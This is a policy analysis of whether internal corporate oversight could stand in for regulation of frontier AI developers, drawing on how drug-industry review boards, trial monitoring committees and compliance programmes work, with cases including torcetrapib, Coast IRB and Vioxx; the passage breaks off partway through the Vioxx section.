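# Internal corporate oversight as a substitute for AI regulation: how review boards and compliance systems work, when companies bypass them, and what this implies for AI developers

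## What is internal oversight, and what would it mean for it to replace regulation?

Internal oversight is how a company checks that its own decisions are safe and legal. It includes review committees, compliance departments, staff training, reporting hotlines and audit teams. Drug makers and nuclear operators in the United States and Europe have used these systems for decades, under government agencies that can inspect, punish or shut down the companies. Such an agency is an external backstop, an outside authority that can step in when a company's own controls fail.

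Whether internal oversight could replace regulation, or work with much weaker regulation, has become a practical question in artificial intelligence. It mainly concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies write and publish their own safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what safeguards each level of capability requires.

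Drug and nuclear companies are a useful comparison because, as with AI developers, the people who understand the hazard best work for the company that profits from it, and much of the harm from a mistake falls on others. Inspectors and courts have also examined these companies' files many times, so there is a record to study. But both industries also had outside regulators, so the record is poor evidence of how internal reviewers would have behaved without them.

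### The parts of internal oversight

An internal oversight body is a committee or office inside a company, or paid by it, that reviews decisions for safety or legality. These bodies operate within the company's compliance programme, which includes its written rules, training, reporting channels, monitoring and discipline. The parts of this system differ most in whether they can stop the company from acting.

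| Part | What it does | Can it stop a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving committee | Reviews a proposal before work starts | Yes; the work needs its consent |
| Advisory committee | Studies the evidence and makes a recommendation | No; management decides |
| Board committee | Watches over management on behalf of the directors | Yes, if the board has given it that power and it hears of the matter in time |
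| Compliance department | Interprets the rules, monitors staff, investigates breaches | Only where managers need its signature |
| Training | Teaches staff the rules and how to raise a concern | No |
| Reporting hotline | Carries a concern past the employee's own manager | No |
| Internal audit | Tests whether the other controls work, and tells the board | No |

Suppose a drug company sells a blood-thinning tablet that patients take twice a day, and it wants to sell a stronger one that they take once a day. Before testing the new tablet on people, it needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects before it starts and can suspend it afterwards. The IRB notices that the consent form leaves out the risk of internal bleeding, and it withholds approval until the company corrects the form. During the trial, a data monitoring committee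 of outside experts reviews the results as they come in and finds too much bleeding among patients over 75. The committee recommends that the company stop enrolling them, and the company agrees, though it could have refused.

The trial succeeds and the regulator licenses the tablet. The compliance department removes a line from the sales leaflet that calls the new tablet safer than the old one, because the trial did not show that. It also trains the sales staff in what they may tell doctors. A saleswoman calls the hotline to report that her manager has told the team to make the claim anyway. Months later, internal audit reviews the hotline's records, finds that nobody followed up on her call, and reports this to the board's audit committee, which orders the chief executive to halt the sales campaign.

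The data monitoring committee, the hotline and the auditors all relied on someone else to act on the information they provided, so it matters a good deal who appoints the reviewers and to whom they report. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the usual corporate answer, the Three Lines Model. Business units make the product and own the risk, specialists such as compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal audit stays out of operations and reports directly to the board. Schuett concedes that senior management can still capture the auditors, and that auditors help only if they can recognise bad practices.

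In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe another way some American drug companies have protected their reviewers. The head of quality control signs a written decision on each batch, and only the chief executive may overrule it, also in writing. Ayres and Braithwaite expect chief executives to do so rarely, since losing a batch matters little to them and an injury after a personal override would be a disaster. This argument is persuasive for a single batch but less so for a product on which the company's whole year depends, because the chief executive may want it approved more than anyone else does.

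A board's power to veto may be useless if the board never learns of the danger. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined OpenAI's rules as of October 2024. A Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership made decisions, and the board could veto them. But the chief executive appointed the group's members, after consulting the board, and the board relied on the group to learn of dangers.

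### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who want internal oversight to replace regulation may mean different arrangements. Ayres and Braithwaite offer a way to distinguish them. Regulating means writing rules, checking that companies follow them and punishing those that do not. A government can hand any of these jobs to companies and keep the rest. With no law at all, the company does all three jobs. Under mandated self-regulation, the company writes its own safety rules and the law requires it to follow them. A government can also write the rules itself and rely on the company's reviewers for most of the checking.

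The standard argument for all of these is that companies know more than officials, act faster and can fit rules to their own circumstances. Braithwaite's fieldwork in the drug industry provides good examples. At one Australian subsidiary of an American firm, head office sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Company inspectors often held doctorates and knew the products. They could also set traps. One quality manager slipped under-strength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them, which a government inspector had no legal power to do.

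Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the difference in speed with a newly discovered industrial carcinogen. A general rule may take years because every affected industry has its own objection, while a single firm can change its own rule at once. A general rule must also cover every firm, so it tends to become either enormously long or too vague to enforce. Governments also cannot check everything. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate that the United States monitored only 1 or 2 per cent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year.

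The drug-industry evidence is more than forty years old, and Ayres and Braithwaite credit only some of the "more reputable companies" with inspection teams like these. More important, the evidence is about companies' ability to regulate themselves, and Ayres and Braithwaite write that companies may be more capable of this but are "not necessarily more willing" to do it.

**With no law at all**, the argument has to be that the company's interest and the public's are close enough. Sometimes they are, as with a food company, which will not last long if it makes its customers ill (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003, *Management-Based Regulation*). Ayres and Braithwaite expect a voluntary programme to stop violations that cost the company money, those that cost it nothing, and even a few profitable ones, to keep staff committed to the rules. They expect management to ignore its reviewers about the other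 profitable violations. The lack of a law also makes rules harder for managers to enforce, because it is easier to make workers wear safety helmets when managers can say that the government insists. US federal AI policy has moved towards this arrangement with the White House accord of September 2026, which formalises industry self-regulation, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

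Coglianese and Lazer call one form of mandated self-regulation "management-based regulation." The law orders each company to make a plan that identifies its hazards, sets out how to control them, and provides for monitoring, correction and staff training. Under such a law, each American meat plant must find the points in its process where contamination could get in, set a limit for each point, and keep records showing that it stayed within the limit. California now requires large frontier AI developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters.

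Coglianese and Lazer would use simpler tools than management-based regulation where those tools work. If an agency can easily measure the harm, it can set a limit and leave the method to the company. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the agency can prescribe the equipment. Management-based regulation is most useful when the harm is hard to measure and the firms differ or change quickly.

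What the law must compel depends on the company's payoffs. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's net gain from carrying out the plan. The company learns M only after planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on its expectation, E(M). Leaving penalties aside, four cases follow.

| Before planning | After planning | What the law must compel |
|---|---|---|
| E(M) > C | M > 0 | Nothing |
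| E(M) < C | M > 0 | Planning |
| E(M) > C | M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| E(M) < C | M < 0 | Both |

Massachusetts assumed that firms needed to be compelled only to plan, and would then act on their plans voluntarily. It required plants that use toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make them, and about 80 per cent of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of their planned projects. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably the one where the law must compel both planning and implementation, and they include food safety in it.

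Requiring companies to fix the hazards they find can discourage them from looking. Suppose a company sees a one-in-ten chance that an investigation will save it $1 million, which makes the investigation worth $100,000 to it. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the investigation will reveal a public hazard, which the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix. The expected value then drops to minus $100,000, and the company does better not to look. An AI developer deciding how hard to test a model for dangerous capabilities may face a similar calculation. The law must therefore require companies to look for hazards as well as fix them, and the agency must be able to tell a serious search from a token one, which is difficult. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government report which found that the inspectors stationed in meat plants typically lacked the expertise to judge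 the plants' plans. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) concluded that such strategies were unlikely to work reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a stricter form called enforced self-regulation. The company writes its own rules, an agency approves them or sends them back, and breaking them becomes an offence. American coal mining already had a similar system, in which mine operators wrote their own roof-support plans and the government approved them. When a roof fall killed one miner and injured another at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan.

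**Relying on the company's reviewers.** After allegations that drug companies had replaced animals that fell ill during safety tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued laboratory rules in 1978. Each laboratory had to set up a quality assurance unit to monitor its studies and report to management, so that managers could not plead ignorance. The companies objected that the unit would write less frankly if officials read its reports. The FDA accepted this, so its inspectors checked that the unit had a working system but did not routinely ask what it had found.

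Keeping reports private encourages candour, but it also means the agency may not learn when management ignores a warning. Ayres and Braithwaite would also keep routine reports private, but they would require the head of compliance to tell the agency whenever management overruled the reviewers, and would make failing to do so a crime. They knew of no scheme that combined all the parts of their model.

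They also think a government should adjust its approach to how a company behaves, which they call responsive regulation. An agency uses persuasion and self-regulation while these work, moves up to enforced self-regulation and then to direct government rules and punishment when they fail, and comes back down when the company improves. They draw this as a pyramid because the agency should seldom need the measures at the top. Unions and public interest groups would also take part, to keep the agency and the company from becoming too close. They argue that the tougher the sanction an agency holds in reserve, the less often it will have to use it. If they are right, internal oversight can replace much routine inspection, but only while companies believe that the agency will act.

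### How companies get round their own controls

A bypass means getting a decision through without the review that the rules call for, or leaving the review unable to say no. The company with the new tablet could do it in several ways:

- Not submitting the decision: it starts the trial without telling the IRB.
- Misdescribing it: it presents the stronger tablet as a change of packaging.
- Choosing a lenient reviewer: after one IRB refuses, it tries another.
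- Overruling the reviewer: an executive releases the leaflet over the compliance department's objection.
- Starving the reviewer of staff or information: two auditors get forty sites to cover, or the bleeding figures arrive late.
- Punishing those who object: the saleswoman loses her job.
- Rewriting the rule: sales leaflets no longer need a compliance signature.

Some of the ways management can put pressure on compliance staff are hard to prevent. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that if management loses control over the staff's careers, it can use their budget to put pressure on them, and if the budget is protected too, it can still refuse their travel requests or reshuffle the team. But Braithwaite also saw many compliance groups in the drug, coal and nursing home industries that frequently won arguments with executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety.

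The motives behind a bypass also vary. In deliberate evasion, people know that the rule applies and conceal what they do. Drift is slower and more innocent. A committee accepts a late safety report because the deadline is tight, then accepts another, and after two years nobody remembers that the report used to come before the vote. Each exception looked reasonable, and the members may sincerely believe that they are still following the rule.

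Companies also need to revise their rules openly and lawfully. A drug company that invents a better quality test should not have to keep running the old one, and Ayres and Braithwaite list such quick revision among the main advantages of letting companies write their own rules. The hard case is a company that announces a revision just as the old rule is about to block something it wants to do. The company has not lied or broken the law, but its reviewer can no longer stop the action. Under enforced self-regulation, the agency would have to approve the new rule before it took effect, whereas a company with purely voluntary rules needs nobody's approval.

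## How do review boards and compliance systems work in the drug industry?

An American drug company can change some of its internal checks whenever it likes, but federal law requires others. A clinical trial must have an IRB and a factory must have a quality control unit, and the law gives both the power to refuse approval. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to have a data monitoring committee, an advertising review committee or a compliance programme, though a company that settles a fraud case may have to accept a compliance programme on the government's terms.

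### Before the first patient

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first file an application with the FDA, which has 30 days to object before the trial may begin and can halt it at any later point. The company also needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), which usually belongs to the hospital or university where the trial takes place, or to a commercial firm that charges for its reviews. Both arrangements create conflicts of interest, since the hospital or university may want the research income and the commercial firm wants repeat business.

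To limit such conflicts, the federal rules in eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* (1981) require each board to have at least five members from more than one profession. At least one must be a scientist, one a non-scientist, and one a person with no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. A member with a stake in a study may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review. The rules require only one outsider, so the institution's employees can still form the majority.

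The members ask whether the trial keeps the risks to its subjects as low as sound design allows, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained. They also check the consent form. Under the rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. An IRB therefore protects the people in the trial and does not judge whether the drug will make society better off.

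An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. Hospital officials may block a study the IRB has approved but may not approve one it has refused. The chair or an experienced member can alone approve minor changes and some low-risk studies, but refusing a study requires a vote at a full meeting. After approval, the IRB must review the study at least once a year, and researchers need its approval for any change except one that removes an immediate hazard. The IRB can suspend a study that departs from the IRB's requirements or has caused unexpected serious harm, and it must promptly report the suspension to the FDA.

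FDA inspectors can read an IRB's minutes, which must record how many members voted each way and why the IRB required changes to a study. If the inspectors find serious faults, the FDA can stop the IRB from approving new studies, stop existing studies from enrolling patients, or disqualify the IRB. The FDA can also refuse to consider data from a trial that no proper IRB reviewed. This may be the most effective sanction against the company, because the company runs the trial to get data to support its application to sell the drug.

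Despite these powers, an IRB depends heavily on what the researchers report to it, and the federal rules do not forbid a company from taking a refused study to a different IRB.

### While the trial runs

Some harms can be detected only by comparing groups of patients. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people, so if a patient in a diabetes trial has one, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the new drug caused it. Someone has to compare how many heart attacks occurred among patients who took the drug and among those who did not. If the company or its doctors made that comparison during the trial, they might change how they ran it, so a data monitoring committee makes the comparison instead and keeps it secret.

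The company pays the committee's members and usually appoints them. There may be as few as three. Most are doctors in the relevant specialty, with at least one statistician, and some committees add an ethicist or someone who has the disease. The FDA acknowledges in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) that these committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor" (the company behind the trial). It recommends that members have no other continuing financial relationship with the company and treat no patients in the trial. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. The FDA recommends one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness, and considers it unnecessary for most other trials. A draft replacement for the 2006 guidance, the FDA's *Use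 of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), had not taken effect by mid-2026.

Company staff may attend an open session of the committee's meetings to hear about topics such as recruitment and missing data. After they leave, the members review the results for each group with the statistician who prepared them. The FDA prefers that this statistician also be independent of the company. Keeping these results from the company lets it change the trial in response to outside news without anyone suspecting that it is chasing a good result. It also keeps executives from having to trade shares or talk to investors while they know how the trial is going.

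Looking at the results repeatedly raises the risk that a useless drug will appear to work. Researchers usually judge a difference between two groups by its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug had no effect. If they test once and accept any p-value below 0.05, that risk is 5 per cent. A stopping rule sets stricter thresholds so that the risk over the whole trial stays at 5 per cent. Two standard rules, named after the statisticians who devised them, set different thresholds. The figures below are for five evenly spaced looks.

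| Rule | p-value needed to stop, from first look to last | Chance that a useless drug appears to work |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.05 each time | About 14% |
| Pocock | 0.016 each time | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0084, 0.023, 0.041 | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes it very hard to stop early, when a few patients can swing the result, and costs little at the end.

These thresholds guide the committee but do not bind it. It may let a trial continue after the drug has passed the threshold for benefit, for instance because a safety problem is emerging. The FDA also considers it usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit to stop a trial. A committee can also recommend stopping for futility, when the trial is unlikely to show anything, or recommend a smaller change such as a lower dose.

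If the committee recommends a change because of serious and unexpected harm, the company must investigate. If the company concludes that the drug is associated with the harm, it must report this to the FDA and to the doctors running the trial, who must tell their IRBs. The committee cannot stop a trial, but its warning should reach others who can. This process has a weak point because the company itself judges whether the drug is associated with the harm. The FDA can ask for the committee's minutes and data after the trial is over.

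### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's torcetrapib trial tested this system with a great deal of money at stake. The drug raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and Pfizer planned to sell it with Lipitor, a cholesterol medicine that brought in $13 billion a year and could lose its patent protection as early as 2010. The trial, known as ILLUMINATE, randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease to torcetrapib with Lipitor (7,533) or Lipitor alone (7,534), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). An IRB at each centre had approved the study. Pfizer planned to follow the patients for an average of four and a half years.

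Pfizer hired the data monitoring committee but could not see the results the committee reviewed. The committee compared deaths every month and a wider range of outcomes every quarter. After its quarterly review in late October 2006, it told Pfizer that the trial could continue. On Thursday 30 November the chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments for heart disease in decades.

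The next day the committee counted 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the others. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports that the committee's preset threshold for acting was a p-value of 0.01 for the difference in deaths. The two groups were almost the same size, so if torcetrapib had no effect, each of the 133 deaths was equally likely to fall in either group. The difference between the groups would then have a standard deviation of about √133, or 11.5 deaths. The actual difference was 31, or 2.7 standard deviations, which gives a rough p-value of 0.007, just under the threshold. If one of the 82 patients who died had been in the other group, the same calculation would give about 0.012, which is above it. The committee also had other evidence, since heart failure and other problems were more common with torcetrapib.

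The committee's warning reached Pfizer on Friday evening, according to Berenson's *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (2006), or early on Saturday, according to an FDA statement carried by DAIC (2006). By 8 a.m. on Saturday, Pfizer's senior executives were discussing it on a conference call, and less than three hours later they decided to stop the trial. Pfizer told the FDA at 4 p.m. and the public shortly after 9 p.m. It abandoned the drug entirely. Berenson put the lost investment at nearly $1 billion, while Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer Ends Clinical Trials for the CETP,Torcetrapib (Illuminate) Due to Safety Concerns* (2006) put it at $800 million. Pfizer's shares then fell 11 per cent, and the company lost $21 billion of market value, according to The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*.

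The full results supported the committee. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) found in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* that torcetrapib was associated with a 58 per cent higher risk of death (95 per cent confidence interval, 14 to 119 per cent). Major cardiovascular events were 25 per cent more likely, and the researchers could not establish why the drug had these effects.

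Pfizer followed the advice within a day, although it was legally free to reject it. That counts in its favour, but by then it had little to gain from refusing. The FDA was unlikely to license a heart drug that had killed more patients than it saved in its own trial, and Pfizer would have had to hide the danger from doctors at more than 100 hospitals and clinics. Berenson also noted that Pfizer had escaped the kind of lawsuits that Merck faced over Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn only after it had become a bestseller. The case is better evidence for keeping results away from the company than for relying on it to follow advice. For more than two years, the executives who most wanted torcetrapib to succeed had no figures or early trends that they could dispute or explain away.

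The committee also needed a trial large enough to reveal the harm. Most new drugs reach the market without a long trial of this kind, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), a release from the institute of one of the trial's investigators. The release argues that if doctors had prescribed torcetrapib to high-risk patients before such a trial, heart attacks among them would not have surprised anyone, and hundreds or even thousands might have died. The FDA praised Pfizer for running the trial so early in the drug's development.

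### In the factory

If the trials go well, the company applies for permission to sell the drug, which no internal body can grant. In the United States, the FDA examines the data and decides. In the European Union, the European Commission decides for many new medicines, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency. The company must also show that it can make the drug to a consistent standard.

Each batch must then pass an internal check. Under eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, an American manufacturer must have a unit with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, including drugs made for it under contract by another firm. The unit also reviews production records to make sure that any errors were fully investigated. Its members are company employees, so they rely for protection on the written procedures that the rule requires and on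 the inspectors who read them. Inspection findings published by FDAnews describe a company whose procedures left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had both reviewed the manufacturing records for a batch of lidocaine cream and released the batch.

The European Union gives this power to a named individual, the Qualified Person. Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, requires every manufacturer to have at least one, with a suitable scientific degree and practical experience. The Qualified Person certifies that each batch was made and tested in line with the law and the drug's licence, and the company may not release a batch without that certificate. The company pays the Qualified Person, as it pays an American quality unit. But the Qualified Person's name is on the certificate, and national authorities can suspend someone who neglects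 the job. This personal risk gives the Qualified Person a reason to refuse a batch that a department may not have, although an individual is also more isolated when refusing.

Both systems are backed by inspectors who can visit the factory. American law treats a drug as adulterated if the company broke the manufacturing rules in making it, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the drug itself. The government can seize such drugs, ask a court to stop production, or prosecute. Courts can convict a responsible executive of a misdemeanour without proof that the executive knew of the violation, which gives senior managers a personal reason to listen to the quality unit.

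### What the company may say about the drug

Most large drug companies send leaflets and advertisements to a review committee before releasing them. A doctor checks the claims against the evidence, a lawyer looks for legal risk, and a regulatory specialist compares the text with the uses the FDA has approved. All three are normally employees or contractors of the company. They can hold back the material, but in the United States this power comes from company policy, so management could take it away. EU law goes somewhat further and requires each company to have a scientific service responsible for information about its medicines.

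The committee matters because outside review usually comes after promotional material is already in use. American companies must send the FDA their promotional material for prescription drugs when they first use it, but in most cases they do not need prior approval. The FDA can then demand that they withdraw a misleading advertisement. If a company promotes a drug for unapproved uses, the Justice Department can bring criminal charges and also sue to recover public money spent on the resulting prescriptions. The committee can review only the material it receives, so the company relies on its compliance programme to stop sales representatives from making claims to doctors that are not in that material.

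### The compliance programme

The US health department has an Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud against public health programmes such as Medicare, for older people, and Medicaid, for people on low incomes. In November 2023 it published HHS OIG's *General Compliance Program Guidance*, which is voluntary. The guidance has seven elements, which Hooper Lundy's *HHS OIG Releases New Compliance Guidance for Healthcare Providers* lists:

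1. Written policies and procedures.
2. Compliance leadership and oversight, which means a compliance officer, a compliance committee and a board that supervises them.
3. Training and education.
4. Ways for staff to reach the compliance officer and disclose problems, such as a hotline.
5. Enforcement of standards, through both penalties and incentives.
6. Risk assessment, auditing and monitoring.
7. A response to each offence that comes to light, including correction of its cause.

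The Inspector General is most insistent about the compliance officer's independence. Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) explains that the officer should report directly to the chief executive or the board, and should neither lead the legal or finance department nor report to it. The officer also should not give legal or financial advice or supervise anyone who does. Otherwise, when a sales campaign breaks the rules, the officer might answer to a finance director who needs the revenue, or to a head of legal who has to defend the company against the accusation the officer wants to investigate. Reporting to the chief executive avoids both problems, unless the chief executive is behind the campaign, in which case the officer needs access to the board.

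Companies should train employees, directors and contractors at least once a year on the compliance programme and the company's main legal risks, with additional training for particular jobs. Sales staff, for example, need to know the anti-kickback law, which makes it a crime to pay doctors for prescribing a drug that a federal programme pays for. They also need to know the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from false bills. Companies can easily prove that staff attended the training, but attendance doesn't show that the training reduces violations.

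Employees whose hotline complaints are ignored can also turn to the False Claims Act. An employee who knows of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually between 15 and 30 per cent. Ignoring a complaint can therefore lead to a Justice Department investigation.

Companies also have an incentive to adopt a voluntary programme because an effective one can lower their fine if they are convicted of a federal crime. Foley & Lardner's *HHS OIG* notes that the seven elements come from the US Sentencing Guidelines, which judges use to set these fines. A programme that only looks effective to a judge can also lower the fine, and it is difficult to tell the two apart after an offence.

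### What a corporate integrity agreement adds

The Inspector General can exclude a company from Medicare, Medicaid and the other federal health programmes, which then stop paying for its products. Few drug companies could easily survive this. When a company settles a fraud case, usually without admitting liability, the Inspector General may offer not to seek exclusion if the company signs a corporate integrity agreement, according to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*. The agreement typically lasts five years.

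Much of the agreement repeats the seven elements, but these are now contractual duties, and the company must show an outsider that it is performing them. It must hire an independent review organisation to examine its work, send the Inspector General an annual report, and disclose certain events, such as overpayments it has received and investigations against it. The Inspector General assigns a monitor, who reads the reports and can visit the company.

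The agreement also sets penalties for lapses that would otherwise break no law. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* records that one health company paid $22,500 because its compliance officer had not reported directly to the board in the first quarter of 2017 and its compliance committee had not met every quarter. In 2018 the Inspector General excluded La Fuente Ocular Prosthetics, an Oklahoma supplier, for five years after it failed to repay an overpayment that its independent reviewer had found. In an ordinary compliance programme, management could have ignored the reviewer's finding.

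Such penalties are usually small. Congress's audit agency, GAO, looked at agreements that began between July 2005 and July 2017. It found that the Inspector General had imposed monetary penalties 41 times, with a median of $18,000 and a maximum of more than $3 million, and had excluded four companies or other parties. Because $18,000 is trivial for a large drug company, the agreement's effectiveness depends on the threat of exclusion. That threat is more believable against a small supplier than against a company whose medicines millions of Medicare patients take, since excluding the company could cut those patients off from their medicines. Some large drug companies have broken the law again while under an agreement.

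## When have drug companies bypassed their own controls?

Investigators and courts have documented failures of most of the controls described above, from the IRB to the corporate integrity agreement. Most public information about these cases comes from plea agreements, lawsuits and congressional hearings. These sources are detailed but not neutral. A plea agreement contains only facts that the company and prosecutors agreed on, and each side in a lawsuit pays its own experts.

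### An invented trial at Coast IRB

In 2008, GAO investigators with no medical expertise sought approval for an experiment that nobody should have approved. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how they invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. They sent the plan to three independent IRBs, which are boards outside the institutions whose research they review. They chose these three because they required less initial paperwork than other boards.

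The plan had obvious warning signs. While the surgeon was out of the room, someone else would pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen. The gel was 2.5 per cent propylene glycol, and the plan did not specify the rest. Testing a device this risky would normally require permission from the FDA as well as an IRB. The investigators avoided the FDA requirement by falsely stating that the agency had already cleared the gel for sale.

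Two of the boards raised so many questions that the investigators gave up. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and a member of the other called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." The third, Coast IRB of Colorado, asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read and then approved the study 7–0.

*Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing record, shows how little the board checked before that vote. The doctor who led the review told the other members that the gel was "probably very safe." A doctor on the board wondered whether the FDA had really cleared it, but nobody checked. The chair relied on the lead reviewer's recommendation and voted without reading the full plan.

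Nobody at Coast knew that the study was fake. But when the committee asked for documents five months later, Coast's staff found within a few hours that the company behind the study did not exist. None of the three boards had questioned the forged medical licence, which was dated 1990 even though doctors in that state must renew every two years.

Coast's revenue came from the companies whose studies it reviewed, and the subcommittee's chairman put it at $9.3 million for the previous year. Coast had sent researchers a coupon for a free review, worth $1,300, inviting them to "coast through your next study." Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the hearing that this was ordinary marketing. He said the board's members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the firm's finances. He also argued that Coast had followed the regulations, which did not require it to verify a doctor's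 licence, and asked why GAO had tested only three boards instead of 40 or 50. Coast complained in a press release, carried by Applied Clinical Trials as *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), that GAO had singled it out without evidence of any crime. It later conceded, in a statement quoted by ProPublica, that it had been mistaken to think its members' credentials were enough protection.

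The FDA concluded that Coast had broken several regulations. Coast agreed to accept no new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new patients into the roughly 300 such studies it was overseeing, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). The agency added that it had no specific knowledge of any earlier Coast study that lacked adequate protections. Within weeks Coast announced that it would close, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

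The FDA, Coast's outside regulator, had already visited it several times. In 2008 the agency sent Coast a warning letter because a previous chief executive had let someone with only a high school education carry out a fast-track review. An FDA official told the hearing that inspectors generally spend a few days at a board and follow two or three studies through its files. An inspection like that can find a missing signature but may not show that members approve plans they have not read.

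GAO's investigators also set up a fake IRB and listed a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president. They registered it with the health department through an online form and advertised fast approval. A real company sent the fake board a study involving invasive surgery, and the company's research coordinator said it had chosen the board for its low price and quick turnaround. Health officials replied that the register was only a contact list and that being on it was not an endorsement, but one of the real boards said the department's recognition had made GAO's fake company look credible.

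Dueber was right that three boards are too few to show how common Coast's kind of review was. But a company looking for a lenient reviewer needs to find only one. If each board had a one-in-ten chance of approving a bad study, and the boards judged independently, a company that tried ten of them would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one approval.

### Commercial review boards since Coast

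Independent boards have become much more important since then. In its 2023 report, GAO found that they made up only 2 per cent of the boards reviewing federally regulated research but reviewed 48 per cent of the research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 per cent in 2012. The 2021 figure may be inflated because the pandemic disrupted university and hospital research. Some independent boards are non-profits, but two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92 per cent of the independent boards' share, or roughly 44 per cent of all research on investigational drugs.

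The case for these boards is that they review studies quickly and carefully. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. The institutions' boards depend largely on unpaid staff with other jobs, and university boards sometimes try to improve a study's design as well as protect its subjects. Commercial boards can pay their members and meet several times a week. Some also forbid members to own shares in the company and keep sales staff out of board meetings. One expert told GAO that the private-equity-backed boards had well-trained staff and that people trusted their reviews.

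Most of the experts GAO interviewed still worried that the pursuit of profit or speed had made these boards less attentive to harm, and three thought that for-profit boards might be more willing to approve a study to please a client. One real case supports this worry. The chairman of the House subcommittee that heard the Coast case said that Copernicus, a commercial board that later became part of WCG, had received reports of fraud but let a trial of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining them.

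Boards at universities and hospitals have conflicts and failures too. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which a quarter of those with a conflict of interest had voted on the study involved. Federal officials found that the University of Alabama at Birmingham's board had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks of a trial on premature babies, including a higher risk of death in one group. They suspended their enforcement action while they worked out what "foreseeable" should mean.

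Inspection results do not establish which kind of board is better. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found serious violations in 7 per cent of its inspections of independent boards and 4 per cent of its inspections overall. Its warning letters most often cited poor minutes and missing written procedures, which are weak evidence of whether a board makes sound decisions.

Inspections are also infrequent. The FDA averaged 133 a year over that period, enough to reach about 13 per cent of the organisations that run boards. The health department's research-protection office averaged seven and reached under 1 per cent. In an update to its recommendations, GAO notes that independent boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated research but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards the FDA picked for inspection. The FDA now plans to visit each independent board at least once every five years. Visiting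 every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what the FDA can manage. The research-protection office said in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its improvements.

Because two companies now do most of the commercial reviewing, a drug company has fewer places to take a refused study. But if either became lax, it would affect a large share of American drug trials.

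### The monitoring board for Vioxx

Merck's VIGOR trial had a data monitoring committee of outside experts, as the FDA recommends. The trial compared Vioxx (rofecoxib), a new painkiller, with naproxen, an older one, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. Patients on Vioxx did have about half as many serious stomach and bowel injuries, according to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, but they also had more heart attacks.

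The committee saw the heart problems while the trial was running. By November 1999, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart trouble, against 41 on naproxen, according to company documents that emerged in later lawsuits and that National Public Radio reported in 2006. The rough calculation used above for torcetrapib gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for this difference, well below the threshold at which the torcetrapib committee acted. The VIGOR committee let the trial continue and asked Merck to prepare a plan for analysing the heart results.

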